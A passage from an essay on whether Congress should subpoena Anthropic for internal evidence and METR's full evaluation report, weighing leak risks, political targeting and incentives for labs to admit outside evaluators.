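A congressional committee can subpoena documents and sworn testimony without a lab's consent, and trade secrecy is not generally a valid reason to refuse. The members of Congress who wrote to Anthropic about the hacking incidents could do little more than complain of the company's "unwillingness" to provide what they had requested, because there is no penalty for refusing a request made by letter. Piper has proposed that Congress subpoena Anthropic. Mowshowitz endorses the idea and wants Congress to read METR's full report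 and learn everything else that Anthropic and Amodei know. A subpoena would also help employees, who are better protected when they are ordered to testify than when they choose to speak on their own.

A congressional subpoena needs the support of the committee's chair or a majority of its members, which makes the choice of target political. The committee's staff are unlikely to know which of thousands of internal charts matter. Secrets could also leak, and Anthropic would have little recourse, because the Constitution protects members of Congress from lawsuits over what they say in official proceedings. Anthropic would then have more reason to fear that rivals would learn from its data than it had with METR.

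Subpoenaing Anthropic alone would also give its competitors a good reason never to invite an evaluator. Anthropic is a target partly because it let METR in and allowed METR to say how much was missing. A committee could avoid this problem by demanding the same categories of evidence from every frontier lab, reading the evidence in closed session, and asking evaluators such as METR to help interpret it. Labs could then no longer explain a refusal by pointing to their competitors, so the committee could learn something from a refusal.
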